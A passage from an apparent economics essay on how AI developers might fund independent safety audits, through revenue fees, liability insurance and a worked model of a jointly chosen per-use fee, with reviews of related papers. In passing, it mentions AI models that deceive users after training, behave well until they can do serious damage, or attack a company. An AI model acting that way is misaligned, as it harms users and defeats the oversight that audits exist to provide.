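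| Revenue figure | Who stands behind it | Fee at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2026: $33.24 billion | The company | $33 million for nine months |
| Anthropic, July–September: about $17 billion | The company | $17 million for the quarter |
| OpenAI, July–September: $10 billion | One unnamed person; OpenAI declined to comment | $10 million for the quarter |
| OpenAI, yearly rate at the end of November: $50 billion | Unnamed people | $50 million a year |
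| OpenAI, yearly rate in late September: nearly $70 billion | Unnamed people | Nearly $70 million a year |

The figures for OpenAI's annual revenue rate conflict. The people who put it at $50 billion in November also said it had barely moved in two months, which contradicts the report of nearly $70 billion in September. The lower figure is more believable because the $10 billion quarter corresponds to $40 billion a year, and the rate would have been somewhat higher by the end of the quarter since revenue was rising quickly.

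A yearly rate is a poor basis for a fee. OpenAI's version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of recent usage, as Hindustan Times explains, so part of it is money the company has not yet earned. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the fund would need one definition for all developers. For example, if a cloud company sold $100 of a developer's AI services and kept $20, the rules would have to specify whether the developer owed the fee on $100 or $80. They would also have to specify whether advertising in ChatGPT, which recently reached $3 billion a year, counts as revenue from use.

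At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic would pay $68 million a year and OpenAI about $40 million. The combined $108 million would fund 108 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. According to Faivre and Cen, the US government set aside at most $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 budget year, less than a tenth of that total.

Two companies don't need 108 audits a year, so a 0.1 percent fee would probably raise more than the fund could use well at first. If the fund instead wanted AAL-3 audits, with access to the inner workings of every model, at five developers, it would need $25 million a year, assuming $5 million per developer, in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI alone could cover that with a fee of about 0.023 percent. Even if the audits cost four times as much, 0.1 percent would be enough.

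The developers could afford a fee of 0.1 percent of revenue. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The fee would have increased that loss by about $16 million, or a little over 2 percent.

Customers would barely notice the fee either. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a 0.1 percent fee is 1 cent per million input tokens and 5 cents per million output tokens. For the lawyer's contract, it averages 1.7 cents per million tokens. For the same job on Gemini 4 Neon, the fee would be 0.5 cents per million. Unlike a fixed fee per token, a percentage fee takes the same share of the price on cheap and expensive models, and the amount charged falls whenever a developer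 cuts its prices.

A revenue fee still does not vary with what customers do. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint. A developer would owe the same 0.1 percent on revenue from these customers as on revenue from a hospital.

### Letting insurers pay for the checks

An insurance premium can reflect risk directly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes in AI Frontiers that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire specialists to do so. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little for the risk and lose the customer if it charged too much.

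Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund through a common pool to rate the safety of cars. Those insurers lose money when a rating is too generous, whereas AI developers paying into a similar pool may prefer generous ratings.

Insurers could base premiums on a model's training compute, its results in safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge more when they can't tell how risky the model is. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. An unreleased model that earned nothing could therefore raise its developer's premium, though it would add nothing to a fee on sales.

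It is less clear that insurers would get the price right. Car insurers handle many claims every year and can see whether highly rated cars do better. AI insurers would start with very few claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. These examples show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they will price it accurately.

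Catastrophes are a harder problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. A $20 billion disaster would bankrupt an insurer with $10 billion, and a $16 trillion disaster, Weil's figure for what COVID-19 cost the United States, would cost it no more. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to pay for audits that make only the larger disaster less likely. Weil accepts that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover.

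He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage if any one of them causes a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act already imposes such a rule on American nuclear operators. This could greatly increase developers' support for a common audit fund, since each would have a financial interest in having its rivals inspected. But the largest disasters would still cause more damage than developers could pay for without going bankrupt.

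Weil also answers that the same precautions help against small and large disasters. Better containment would make another break-in like the one at Hugging Face less likely, and might also stop something much worse. The overlap is probably smaller for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because its insurer would receive few claims beforehand. Mandatory insurance also needs a law, while developers could set up a fund by agreement. Even with such a law, audits aimed at rare and very large disasters would need money besides premiums, which a common fund could provide.

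## A worked example of the fee that AI developers would choose together

A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would probably raise more than a common fund could use well at first. That calculation doesn't establish what fee the developers would choose together, or how far it would be from the efficient one. As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have published an economic model in which AI developers jointly set a usage fee to pay for audits.

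A few published models come close to this example. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models companies that pay an AI provider per token and asks how much each side will spend on safety, but the fee is the provider's income and does not pay for an auditor. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a regulator arranges cooperation between AI labs and charges them a fee per deal to pay for alignment research. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator that can order audits and impose penalties but cannot charge for use.

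Outside AI, *Comparing Certification and Self-regulation* (Mysliveček, 2008) compares an industry's own quality body with an outside certifier, where each chooses its fee and its standard. The industry body charges nothing, which is also best for society. But tests are free in the basic version of the model, so there are no testing costs for a fee to cover, and charging one only reduces trade.

In the model below, the fee pays for audits. The model combines textbook assumptions with invented numbers, so it can illustrate why a fee would be too low, but we can't use it to work out what any real developer should pay.

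### How the developers compete

In this example, n identical developers each choose how much to sell, and the price adjusts until users buy the total. This model, called Cournot competition, suits an industry that is short of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an AI lab's registration statement, according to which demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity.

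The price of one unit of use is

price = a + v(A) − Q

Q is the total use of all developers' models, and a is the most any user would pay for a unit without audits. Each further unit goes to a user who values it one dollar less. A is total spending on audits, and v(A) is the amount audits add to every user's willingness to pay for a unit. Each unit costs c to supply, and the developer also pays the fee f on it. The fund spends everything it collects, so A = fQ.

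Each use also does harm worth h(A) to outsiders, and this harm falls as audit spending rises. v and h are separate terms because users have little reason to pay for other people's safety. For example, AI Frontiers describes a rogue AI model that attacks a company without directly harming its own developer or user, so customers have no reason to demand a safer one.

The developers first agree on the fee. Each then chooses its sales, treating the audit budget as fixed. Selling one more unit earns a developer its margin, which is the price minus c and f. But the extra unit also lowers the price by a dollar on everything else the developer sells. It therefore stops when its margin in dollars equals the number of units it sells. Adding up all n developers gives

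Q = n(a − c + v(A) − f)/(n + 1)

Each developer sells q units at a margin of q dollars, so it earns q². Together, the n developers sell Q = nq units and earn nq² = Q²/n. The user who values the service most would pay Q dollars more than the price, and the last user to buy gains almost nothing. The average gain is Q/2 per unit, so users gain Q²/2 in total.

### The fee they would choose

Joint profit and users' gain both grow with total use, Q, so developers and users both want the fee that maximizes Q. By the formula for Q, this is the fee that maximizes v(A) − f.

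Raising the fee by one cent takes a cent off this difference. It also brings in a cent on each of Q units, so the fund can spend Q cents more on audits. If v′(A) is what the next dollar of audits adds to each user's willingness to pay, that willingness rises by v′(A)Q cents. A higher fee increases use as long as this is more than one cent, so the developers stop at

v′(A)Q = 1

At this point, the last dollar spent on audits adds one dollar to the total that users would be willing to pay. If AI use did not harm outsiders, the developers would have chosen the efficient per-use fee without being told to.

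The example assumes that a − c = 10 and v = 0.6√A, so quadrupling audit spending doubles its value to users. The rule then gives √A = 0.3Q, which makes the fee 0.09Q. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives the results below. Money is in dollars, and the units of use are arbitrary.

| | One developer | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly chosen fee per unit | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Audit spending | 2.5 | 6.7 |
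| Total use, without and with the scheme | 5.00 → 5.24 | 8.00 → 8.62 |
| Price above production cost | 5.00 → 5.71 | 2.00 → 2.93 |
| Joint profit | 25.0 → 27.4 | 16.0 → 18.6 |
| Users' gain | 12.5 → 13.7 | 32.0 → 37.2 |

Four developers choose a higher fee than one would because together they sell more, and each dollar spent on audits reassures every user. With ten developers, the fee would be 0.89 and audit spending would be 8.8.

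With four developers, the price rises by 93 cents, more than the 78-cent fee. Developers pass on n/(n + 1) of the fee to users, where n is the number of developers, so four developers pass on 80 percent, or 62 cents. The other 31 cents come from users' greater willingness to pay. Users don't mind the increase, because the service is now worth $1.55 more to them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for outside verification, just as drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and contends that the cost of those reviews falls on the companies and not on end users. Most of a per-use fee, however, ends up in the price users pay, no matter who sends the money to the fund. Mysliveček also finds that a certification fee raises the price, though by less than the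 fee.

The fees in the table are far larger than 0.1 percent of revenue because they are based on the assumption that users care a great deal about audits. However much users care, when v grows with the square root of A, the jointly chosen fee is half of what audits add to a user's willingness to pay. So developers would settle on 0.1 percent of the price if audits made users willing to pay about 0.2 percent more. That seems plausible for a hospital or a bank, though it may not be for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

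The results also depend on developers treating the audit budget as fixed when they decide how much to sell. This is reasonable if the fund sets its budget a year ahead. If the four developers took into account that their own sales pay for audits, each would sell a little more to enlarge the fund, and this extra competition would reduce their profits. They would then prefer a fee of about 0.52, which pays for 4.6 of audits instead of 6.7.

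### Per-use fees, lump sums and gifts

Instead of charging a per-use fee, the developers could jointly agree on a lump sum that doesn't depend on sales, or each could decide separately how much to give. The table compares these arrangements for four developers, still assuming no harm to outsiders. Profit is what remains after paying for audits.

| How they pay | Rule for audit spending | Audit spending | Joint profit | Users' gain |
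|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Separate gifts | v′Q = n(n + 1)/2 = 10 | 0.06 | 16.4 | 32.9 |
| Joint lump sum | v′Q = (n + 1)/2 = 2.5 | 1.04 | 17.0 | 36.0 |
| Joint per-use fee | v′Q = 1 | 6.69 | 18.6 | 37.2 |

The per-use fee pays for more than six times as much auditing as the lump sum and over a hundred times as much as gifts. The second column shows how much the last dollar of audits must be worth to users before developers are willing to spend it. With gifts, that dollar must be worth $10 to users.

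A lump sum does worse than a fee because developers capture only part of the value that audits create. Suppose audits make every user willing to pay one cent more per unit. Competition leads the developers to sell more, so the price rises by only 0.2 cents. The additional sales earn them about another 0.2 cents for each unit they already sell, for a total gain of 0.4 cents. In general, n developers capture 2/(n + 1) of the value, a share that shrinks as the number of developers grows.

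With a lump sum, developers pay the full cost of audits but capture only 40 cents of each dollar of value, so they stop funding audits when the last dollar spent is worth $2.50 to users. With a per-use fee, they shift much of the cost to users. A one-cent fee takes 0.2 cents off their margin and costs them another 0.2 cents in lost sales, so they bear 40 percent of the cost and get 40 percent of the benefit. Because these shares are equal, the developers choose the efficient per-use fee.

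A single developer follows the same rule whether it pays by fee or by lump sum, because 2/(n + 1) equals 1 when n = 1. It would spend slightly more with a lump sum, 2.7 instead of 2.5, because it sells more when there is no fee on each unit.

Gifts have the same problem as the lump sum, and they also invite free riding. A developer that gives a dollar bears the whole cost but receives only a quarter of the 40 cents, while its three rivals share the rest. With ten developers, total gifts would shrink to 0.0025. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model of who would pay to audit the human skills that a company keeps as a fallback for its AI. An insurer acting alone would pay for no auditing, the insurer and the audited company together would want some, and society would want at least that much.

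AI developers' other safety commitments face the same problem. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases because it no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense in a fast-moving race. Like a cash gift, such a guarantee burdens one company while its rivals share the benefit.

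The lump sum, like a flat membership due, does not discourage use. Tsoy draws the same distinction between per-token and subscription charges for companies that buy AI services. An authority that could set the lump sum would therefore do better than it could with any per-use fee. With four developers, it would collect 12.1 for audits, and users and developers together would gain 58.0, compared with 55.7 under the per-use fee. But the developers would not agree to it, because their own profit would drop to 11.3, below the 16 they earn with no audits. A voluntary scheme therefore has to give up the best way of collecting the money in order to raise a reasonable amount.

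All of this assumes that none of the fee revenue goes back to the industry. If the fund returned money to the developers, they could use the fee as a disguised price rise.

The per-use fee also gives each developer a strong reason to leave. Suppose one of the four stops paying while the others keep the fee at 0.78, and users trust all four as much as the remaining audits justify. The developer that leaves takes some of its rivals' customers because its costs are now lower. Its profit rises from 4.6 to 7.4, while each of the three that stay earns 3.8, less than the 4.0 it would earn with no scheme. The three would do best to cut the fee to about 0.14. Total audit spending would then fall from 6.7 to 0.9, which is less than a lump-sum agreement among all four would raise.

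The fund could reduce this temptation by publishing the names of the developers it audits, so that a developer that leaves also loses its users' trust. But a developer outside the fund would still benefit from some of the trust the audits create, since customers often judge the industry as a whole.

### What changes when outsiders are harmed

The efficient fee maximises profit plus users' gain minus harm to outsiders:

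Q²/n + Q²/2 − h(A)Q

At the developers' preferred fee, Q is at its peak, so a slightly higher fee leaves total use, profit and users' gain almost unchanged. But it raises audit spending by Q for each dollar added to the fee. This reduces the harm from each use by −h′(A)Q, where h′(A) is negative because audits reduce harm. With Q uses, the total benefit to outsiders is

−h′(A)Q²

Since this is positive, the developers' fee is too low. Raising it slightly would cost them and their users almost nothing and would benefit outsiders.

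For four developers, let h = 3 − 0.6√A, so that each use does $3 of harm if there are no audits.

| | Fee | Audit spending | Joint profit | Users' gain | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Developers' choice | 0.78 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 37.2 | 12.5 | 43.3 |
| Efficient per-use fee | 2.1 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 34.6 | 3.9 | 47.9 |

The developers choose a fee that is a little over a third of the efficient one, but it achieves about 80 percent of the possible improvement because the first few audits do the most good. Developers pay for those audits because their users value them too. Raising the fee to the efficient level would reduce the developers' profit by 1.3, but they would still be better off than with no scheme. They would probably resist the higher fee in negotiations but might accept it if the alternative were no audits.

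A higher fee helps outsiders mainly by discouraging use, but only when there is little auditing. With no audits, the last unit sold is worth $2 more to its buyer than it costs to produce and does $3 of harm, so society would be better off without it. At the developers' chosen fee, the last unit is worth $2.93 more than its production cost and does $1.45 of harm. Losing that unit would make society worse off, so the case for a still higher fee depends entirely on the audits it would pay for.

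van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, find the same bias in environmental certification. In their model, firms voluntarily meet a standard in return for a label that lets them charge more, and the environment benefits everyone whether or not they buy the product. If the industry runs the programme, it chooses the standard that would be right if there were no such public benefit. The choice doesn't change however large the benefit becomes, because customers won't pay for something they receive anyway.

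Their industry also keeps the programme smaller than society would want, because it aims for the highest profit per member. If it had to admit every firm that met the standard, new members would compete the profits away and the industry would have no reason to start the programme. The four developers in the fee model face no new entrants. Real entrants would need large sums to train a frontier model, but over several years they could still reduce the gains that made the agreement attractive.

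If part of the harm from AI fell on the developers themselves, the fee they chose together would be closer to the efficient one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe at any lab as destroying what every lab has at stake. A lab acting alone considers only its own potential loss, while labs that coordinate consider the losses of all of them. Developers who feared such an event would therefore support a higher joint fee, though their separate donations would reflect much less of the danger. Labs that coordinate still leave out users' gains and outsiders' losses, so Gan distinguishes what is best for the labs from what is best for society.

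A public body could also push the fee up. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a public body approve the fund's budget and fees, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the regulator of American auditors. In the example, the public body would need to demand almost three times the fee that the developers prefer.

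### Users who care about audits to different degrees

In 1975, the economist Michael Spence pointed out a problem that arises even when nobody outside the market is harmed. A seller that charges everyone the same price focuses mostly on the marginal user, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying, because that user limits what it can charge. But the best choice for society depends on the benefit to all users. The fee model avoids this problem by assuming that audits are worth the same to everyone.

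Suppose a single developer has no production costs and ten customers. Three are hospitals that would each pay $20 for an unaudited model and $30 for an audited one. The other seven are hobbyists who would each pay $10 in either case. With or without an audit, the developer earns the most by charging everyone $10, because a higher price would lose all seven hobbyists and bring in at most $90. If an audit costs $20, the developer gains nothing by paying for it, even though it would be worth a combined $30 to the hospitals.

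The bias can also go the other way, toward too much auditing. Suppose five enthusiasts would pay $10 with or without an audit, while five cautious customers would pay $6 without one and $10 with one. Without an audit, the developer charges $6 and earns $60. If it buys an audit for $30, it can charge everyone $10 and earn $70 after that expense. The developer gains $10, but the enthusiasts lose $20 in total, and the audit costs $10 more than the $20 of value it creates for the cautious customers.

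Both cases resemble parts of the AI market. A casual subscriber who might cancel next month is a marginal user who probably cares little about audits, so the fee would be too low. But a cautious bank that hasn't bought anything yet is also a marginal user, and a developer trying to attract it might pay for more auditing than its existing customers want.

In a related result, Mysliveček finds that even an industry body that charges no fee sets the right standard only if producers capture everything that users gain from a slightly higher one. If producers capture less, the standard is too low.

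The bias shrinks when developers can charge different customers different prices. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes subscriptions, minimum-spend plans and discounts for heavy use, and gives Anthropic's plans at $20 to $200 a month as an example. If the hospitals buy a more expensive plan than the hobbyists do, the developer can recover the cost of an audit from the hospitals without losing other customers.

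Such pricing also weakens the case for collecting the fee per token. According to Toulouse School of Economics, the efficient price of a token is the cost of processing one more token. A per-use fee pushes the price above that cost. Developers who make most of their profit from subscriptions could instead pay for audits out of that income and leave the token price alone, but they would then have a weaker incentive to pay for enough audits, as they would with a lump sum.

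### Unequal developers

Differences in cost alone would not make developers disagree about the fee. In Cournot competition, a rise in v(A) − f increases every developer's sales by the same amount, whatever its costs. As long as all developers stay in business and pay the same fee per unit, those with the lowest and highest costs want the same fee.

Differences in reputation are more divisive. Suppose one of the four developers is so well trusted that shared audits raise its customers' willingness to pay by only half as much as they do for its rivals' customers. With the fee at 0.78, its sales would fall from 2 to about 1.5, while each rival's would rise to about 2.3. It would lose customers even if the audits were free, because the audits would narrow its lead in trust. With four developers, a developer gains from free audits only if its customers value them more than three-quarters as much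 as its rivals' customers do on average.

The developer with the best safety record might therefore oppose a common fund for commercial reasons, even if it supports auditing in principle. It might prefer to buy its own audit and advertise the result, which would impress customers most if its competitors had no similar result to show.

Developers also differ in how easily they could pass an audit. Mysliveček assumes that some producers can improve quality more cheaply than others. A higher standard raises the price equally for all certified producers but costs the efficient ones less. An industry body that maximises total profit therefore sets a standard that some of the least efficient members can't profitably meet. If each test costs money, it sets an even higher standard, because fewer members need fewer tests. In AI, a fund run by large developers might choose demanding audits partly because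 small competitors would fail them.

### Audits that users cannot judge

The weakest assumption is probably that users know how much auditing the fund pays for and value it accordingly. Few users will read an audit report, and the most revealing parts may be confidential.

If users could not tell whether any audits took place, v(A) would be zero, and so would the fee developers chose. The audits would still protect outsiders, so with four developers and the same harm as before, the efficient fee would be about 0.6.

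A partial loss of trust would reduce audit spending more than proportionally. If users' response, v, were halved from 0.6√A to 0.3√A, the developers' fee would fall from 0.78 to 0.18 and audit spending would fall from 6.7 to 1.5, a drop of more than three-quarters. Users also need some way to tell whether a label is still credible. Van 't Veld and Kotchen find that, when monitoring is imperfect, much depends on whether consumers can work out that a programme has grown too large to enforce its own standard.

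The opposite danger is that users trust the audits too much. If a published pass impressed them regardless of how the auditors had reached it, developers could get most of the commercial benefit from cheap, shallow audits. Spending more might not help, because an auditor may come to serve the company it is supposed to check. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that such auditors can make oversight less effective. In that case, h(A) would not fall as the fund grew, and the calculation of the efficient fee would no longer hold.

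Even if the audits are sound, a weak response from users makes agreement harder. With v at 0.3√A and the same harm to outsiders, the efficient fee is about 1.2, more than six times what the developers would choose. Their own fee would achieve about 60 percent of the possible improvement, down from 80. The efficient fee would leave them with a joint profit of 15.1, compared with 16 without audits, so they would accept it only if somebody compelled them or offered something in return.

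## Models of competition and safety spending in AI markets

In the worked example, developers could make AI safer only by paying into the audit fund. In practice, developers and the companies that build products on their models also do their own safety work, and competition affects how much each of them spends on it. Several economic models from 2025 and 2026 examine this effect. None includes a fee for auditors, but they help show where an audit fund would add to safety and where companies would do the work anyway.

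### One provider, several clients and the cost of accidents

Tsoy models a single provider that rents its AI model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages an agency's reputation. Extra safety training makes these accidents rarer.

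Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. It bargains with each client over the access fee, which the provider keeps.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell, as the developers did in the worked example.

If the provider collects p pieces of data and a client adds k, the client's cost per unit sold is

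c + b/(k + p^r)^s

Here c is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive accidents are, and s sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The total T = k + p^r measures how safe the client's version of the model is.

A client adds data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs:

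s·b·G/T^(s+1) = d

G is the profit a client gains for each dollar taken off its unit cost, and d is the price of a piece of data. This rule gives every client a target for T that doesn't depend on the provider. Clients make up the difference if the provider collects less than the target, and add nothing if it reaches the target alone.

### Why clients overspend and the provider underspends

A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. For each unit it already sells, a one-cent cut in its unit cost earns it g cents, where

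g = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

There are m clients, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With four clients and γ = 0.8, g is 1.36. A client that buys more safety gains 1.36 cents, but the other three lose 0.91 cents in total, so the four together gain only 0.45 cents. Each client therefore buys more safety than would maximise their joint profit.

Customers also benefit from the lower costs. Tsoy adds their gains to profits and calls the sum market welfare. By this measure, the same cut is worth 1.23 cents, so the clients still overspend, but only slightly. With four clients, they overspend by this measure only if γ is above two-thirds, and with two clients they never do.

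The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays for its data before it bargains. The clients would collectively be willing to pay it to do more safety work, but each negotiates alone and keeps part of the gain. A subscription here is a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model. If the provider charges one and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider collects 50 cents of each dollar that its safety work is worth to clients.

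The provider collects less with a token-based fee than with a subscription, because the fee makes each additional sale more expensive for the client, which then loses customers to rivals. In the four-client example, paying the provider $1 in token fees costs the client $1.36, so the client agrees to pay less and the provider collects about 37 cents of each dollar of value. If r is one-half and clients are also adding data, a provider paid by subscription collects a quarter of the amount of data that would maximize joint profit, compared with 13 percent under token fees.

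This is consistent with the worked example, in which a per-use fee paid for far more auditing than a lump sum. The fee in that example went to an outside fund, whereas in Tsoy's model it is the reward for doing safety work, and charging by the token makes that reward smaller.

In his model, a per-use audit fee would raise the cost of running the AI. Suppose the fee equaled 1 percent of the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of supply. Clients would then sell 1 percent less and, with s = 1, aim for about 0.5 percent less safety. The audits would be worthwhile only if their benefits exceeded these losses. With a fee of 0.1 percent of the provider's revenue, the losses would be tiny.

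### How the number of clients affects safety

The table shows results from Tsoy's formulas with invented numbers. The calculations assume γ = 0.8, r = ½, s = 1, equal bargaining power, the same price of data for everyone, and a market large enough for two clients to aim for a total of 6.5. A provider that does no extra safety training still contributes 1, the model's basic level of safety. In each cell, the first figure is for subscriptions and the second is for token fees.

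| Clients | Provider's contribution | Each client's contribution | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 4.1 / 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 0 / 0 | 3.6 / 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 / 3.1 | 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 3.1 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

As the number of clients grows, total safety falls at first because each client sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. But the provider's data helps every client, so collecting it becomes more worthwhile as clients are added. Eventually the provider does all the safety work, and total safety rises slightly.

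With ten clients, the provider spends less on safety under token fees, but the clients make up the difference, so products are just as safe but the safety costs more. With 20 clients, the clients don't make up the difference, so token fees lead to less safe products.

With four clients that are still adding data, total safety falls as product similarity (γ) rises to about 0.78, because fiercer competition leaves each client less profit to protect. Above that level, total safety rises with similarity, because a small cost advantage wins more customers.

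### Audits and accident harm in the same model

In Tsoy's model, a regulator, rather than the industry, pays for audits. It uses them to enforce a minimum level of safety, at a fixed administrative cost, and its fines are large enough that everyone complies. The minimum raises safety if it is above the level clients already achieve, and otherwise has no effect. If it is too strict, clients may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market.

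As long as clients are still adding data, requiring the provider to do a moderate minimum of safety work would raise the industry's joint profit, because the provider would otherwise do too little. The industry might therefore welcome such a requirement. Tsoy also suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved, which is the closest his paper comes to a common fund.

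Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to audit fees. The model covers frequent, fairly small errors and leaves out catastrophes. It assumes identical clients, which rules out a large, careful bank competing with a small, careless one. When clients are allowed to differ, in an appendix, their behaviour is similar but the formulas are harder to interpret. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, which is a particularly strong assumption for an audit fund because it requires auditors to find and report every violation.

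The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Another appendix adds it, in the form h₀ + h₁/T^s per unit sold, where h₀ is the harm that no amount of safety data can remove. The social value of a one-cent cut in a client's cost, per unit sold, then changes by

h₁/b − h₀/(the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of supply)

The first term raises the best level of safety spending, because more data makes each use less harmful. The second lowers it, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so people buy more of them and suffer more of the remaining harm.

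Even modest harm to consumers could reverse the conclusion that clients overspend. In the four-client example, if data could eventually remove all of that harm (h₀ = 0), clients spend too little once the harm exceeds about 14 percent of their own accident costs. Harm to outsiders would have the same effect, provided it didn't change what customers buy. Some accidents could harm the public by more than that, for example when a chatbot helps a criminal and the client firm loses only a little business.

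Making the provider legally liable might not increase safety spending much. If a regulator shifts part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher access fees and safety spending stays the same. But adding liability beyond what clients already bear raises safety spending if the provider can prevent most of the accidents.

### Weak rules on client firms can backfire

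*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety level for client firms can reduce safety, whereas in Tsoy's model it never makes anyone less safe. The paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals or law firms. The developer first chooses how safe and capable to make the model. The specialist can then improve it, and the two share the revenue.

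A simplified case that leaves out capability shows how a minimum safety requirement can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $1 of revenue, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.45, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist would still have to meet the requirement. Total safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

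| | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | $0.23 | $0.02 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

The last row illustrates a second result. Strong enough rules for both companies let each spend more on safety without worrying that the other will take advantage, and both earn more than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove both results for a broad class of cases with quadratic costs. Rules that apply only to the developer don't backfire.

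The two models differ partly because Tsoy assumes that every piece of data costs a client the same. His clients aim for the same total whatever the provider does, so a weak rule doesn't change that total. A provider that leaves safety to its clients also gets a lower fee, because the two sides bargain after the provider chooses. In the simplified case, by contrast, the developer keeps half the revenue however much work it leaves to the specialist.

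Rising costs seem more realistic for flaws deep inside a model. A hospital can collect examples of bad medical answers fairly cheaply, but it would struggle to fix a model that learned during training to deceive its users. An audit fund should therefore examine developers first. Developers who control the fund might prefer light checks on their clients' products, because in the example a weak rule on the specialist raises the developer's profit by a fifth.

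### Competition over when to release a model

Tsoy says little about competition between AI developers. In an appendix, Tsoy suggests that competition between providers would lower access fees but leave safety spending unchanged, as long as clients can't easily switch. Two other papers from 2026 focus on competition between developers.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two developers that can release a model immediately or test it first and release it later. A developer that releases an unsafe model pays for part of the damage and withdraws the model. If only one developer releases early and its model proves safe, that developer keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

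Suppose two developers each have a model with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns $1 billion in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its developer $1 billion. Releasing immediately loses $100 million on average in the first period. Waiting avoids this loss if tests are perfect, so the developers would earn more together by waiting. But if the first to release would keep 90 percent of the market and the two models share the same flaws, a head start is worth $180 million on average. That is more than the $100 million loss, so both release immediately.

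If the models' flaws are unrelated, the head start is worth only $81 million, because there is a smaller chance that both models are safe and have to share the market. Each developer then does what it expects the other to do. It won't release first, because that would cost $100 million, more than the head start is worth. But if its rival is releasing anyway, the two share the market and the loss, so releasing too costs only $50 million. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out.

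Competition can also make developers too cautious. When tests are unreliable and developers' AI models are alike, each developer may wait for another to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This is free riding on information, and developers could do the same with audits if the findings about one model apply to its competitors.

Choi and colleagues also calculate what share of the damage a developer should pay for. If a disaster costs society $10 billion and users gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, the developer should be liable for $5 billion, because it receives only half the benefit of a safe release. This would lead a single developer to release at the best time, but two competitors could still race to release first.

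An audit fund would mostly buy better testing. In this model, better tests make each developer less eager to release early, but they also strengthen the case for waiting, so developers may still release too soon. To prevent a race, the agreement would have to require developers to wait for the auditors' results, which could raise antitrust concerns because rivals would be agreeing to delay their products.

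*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

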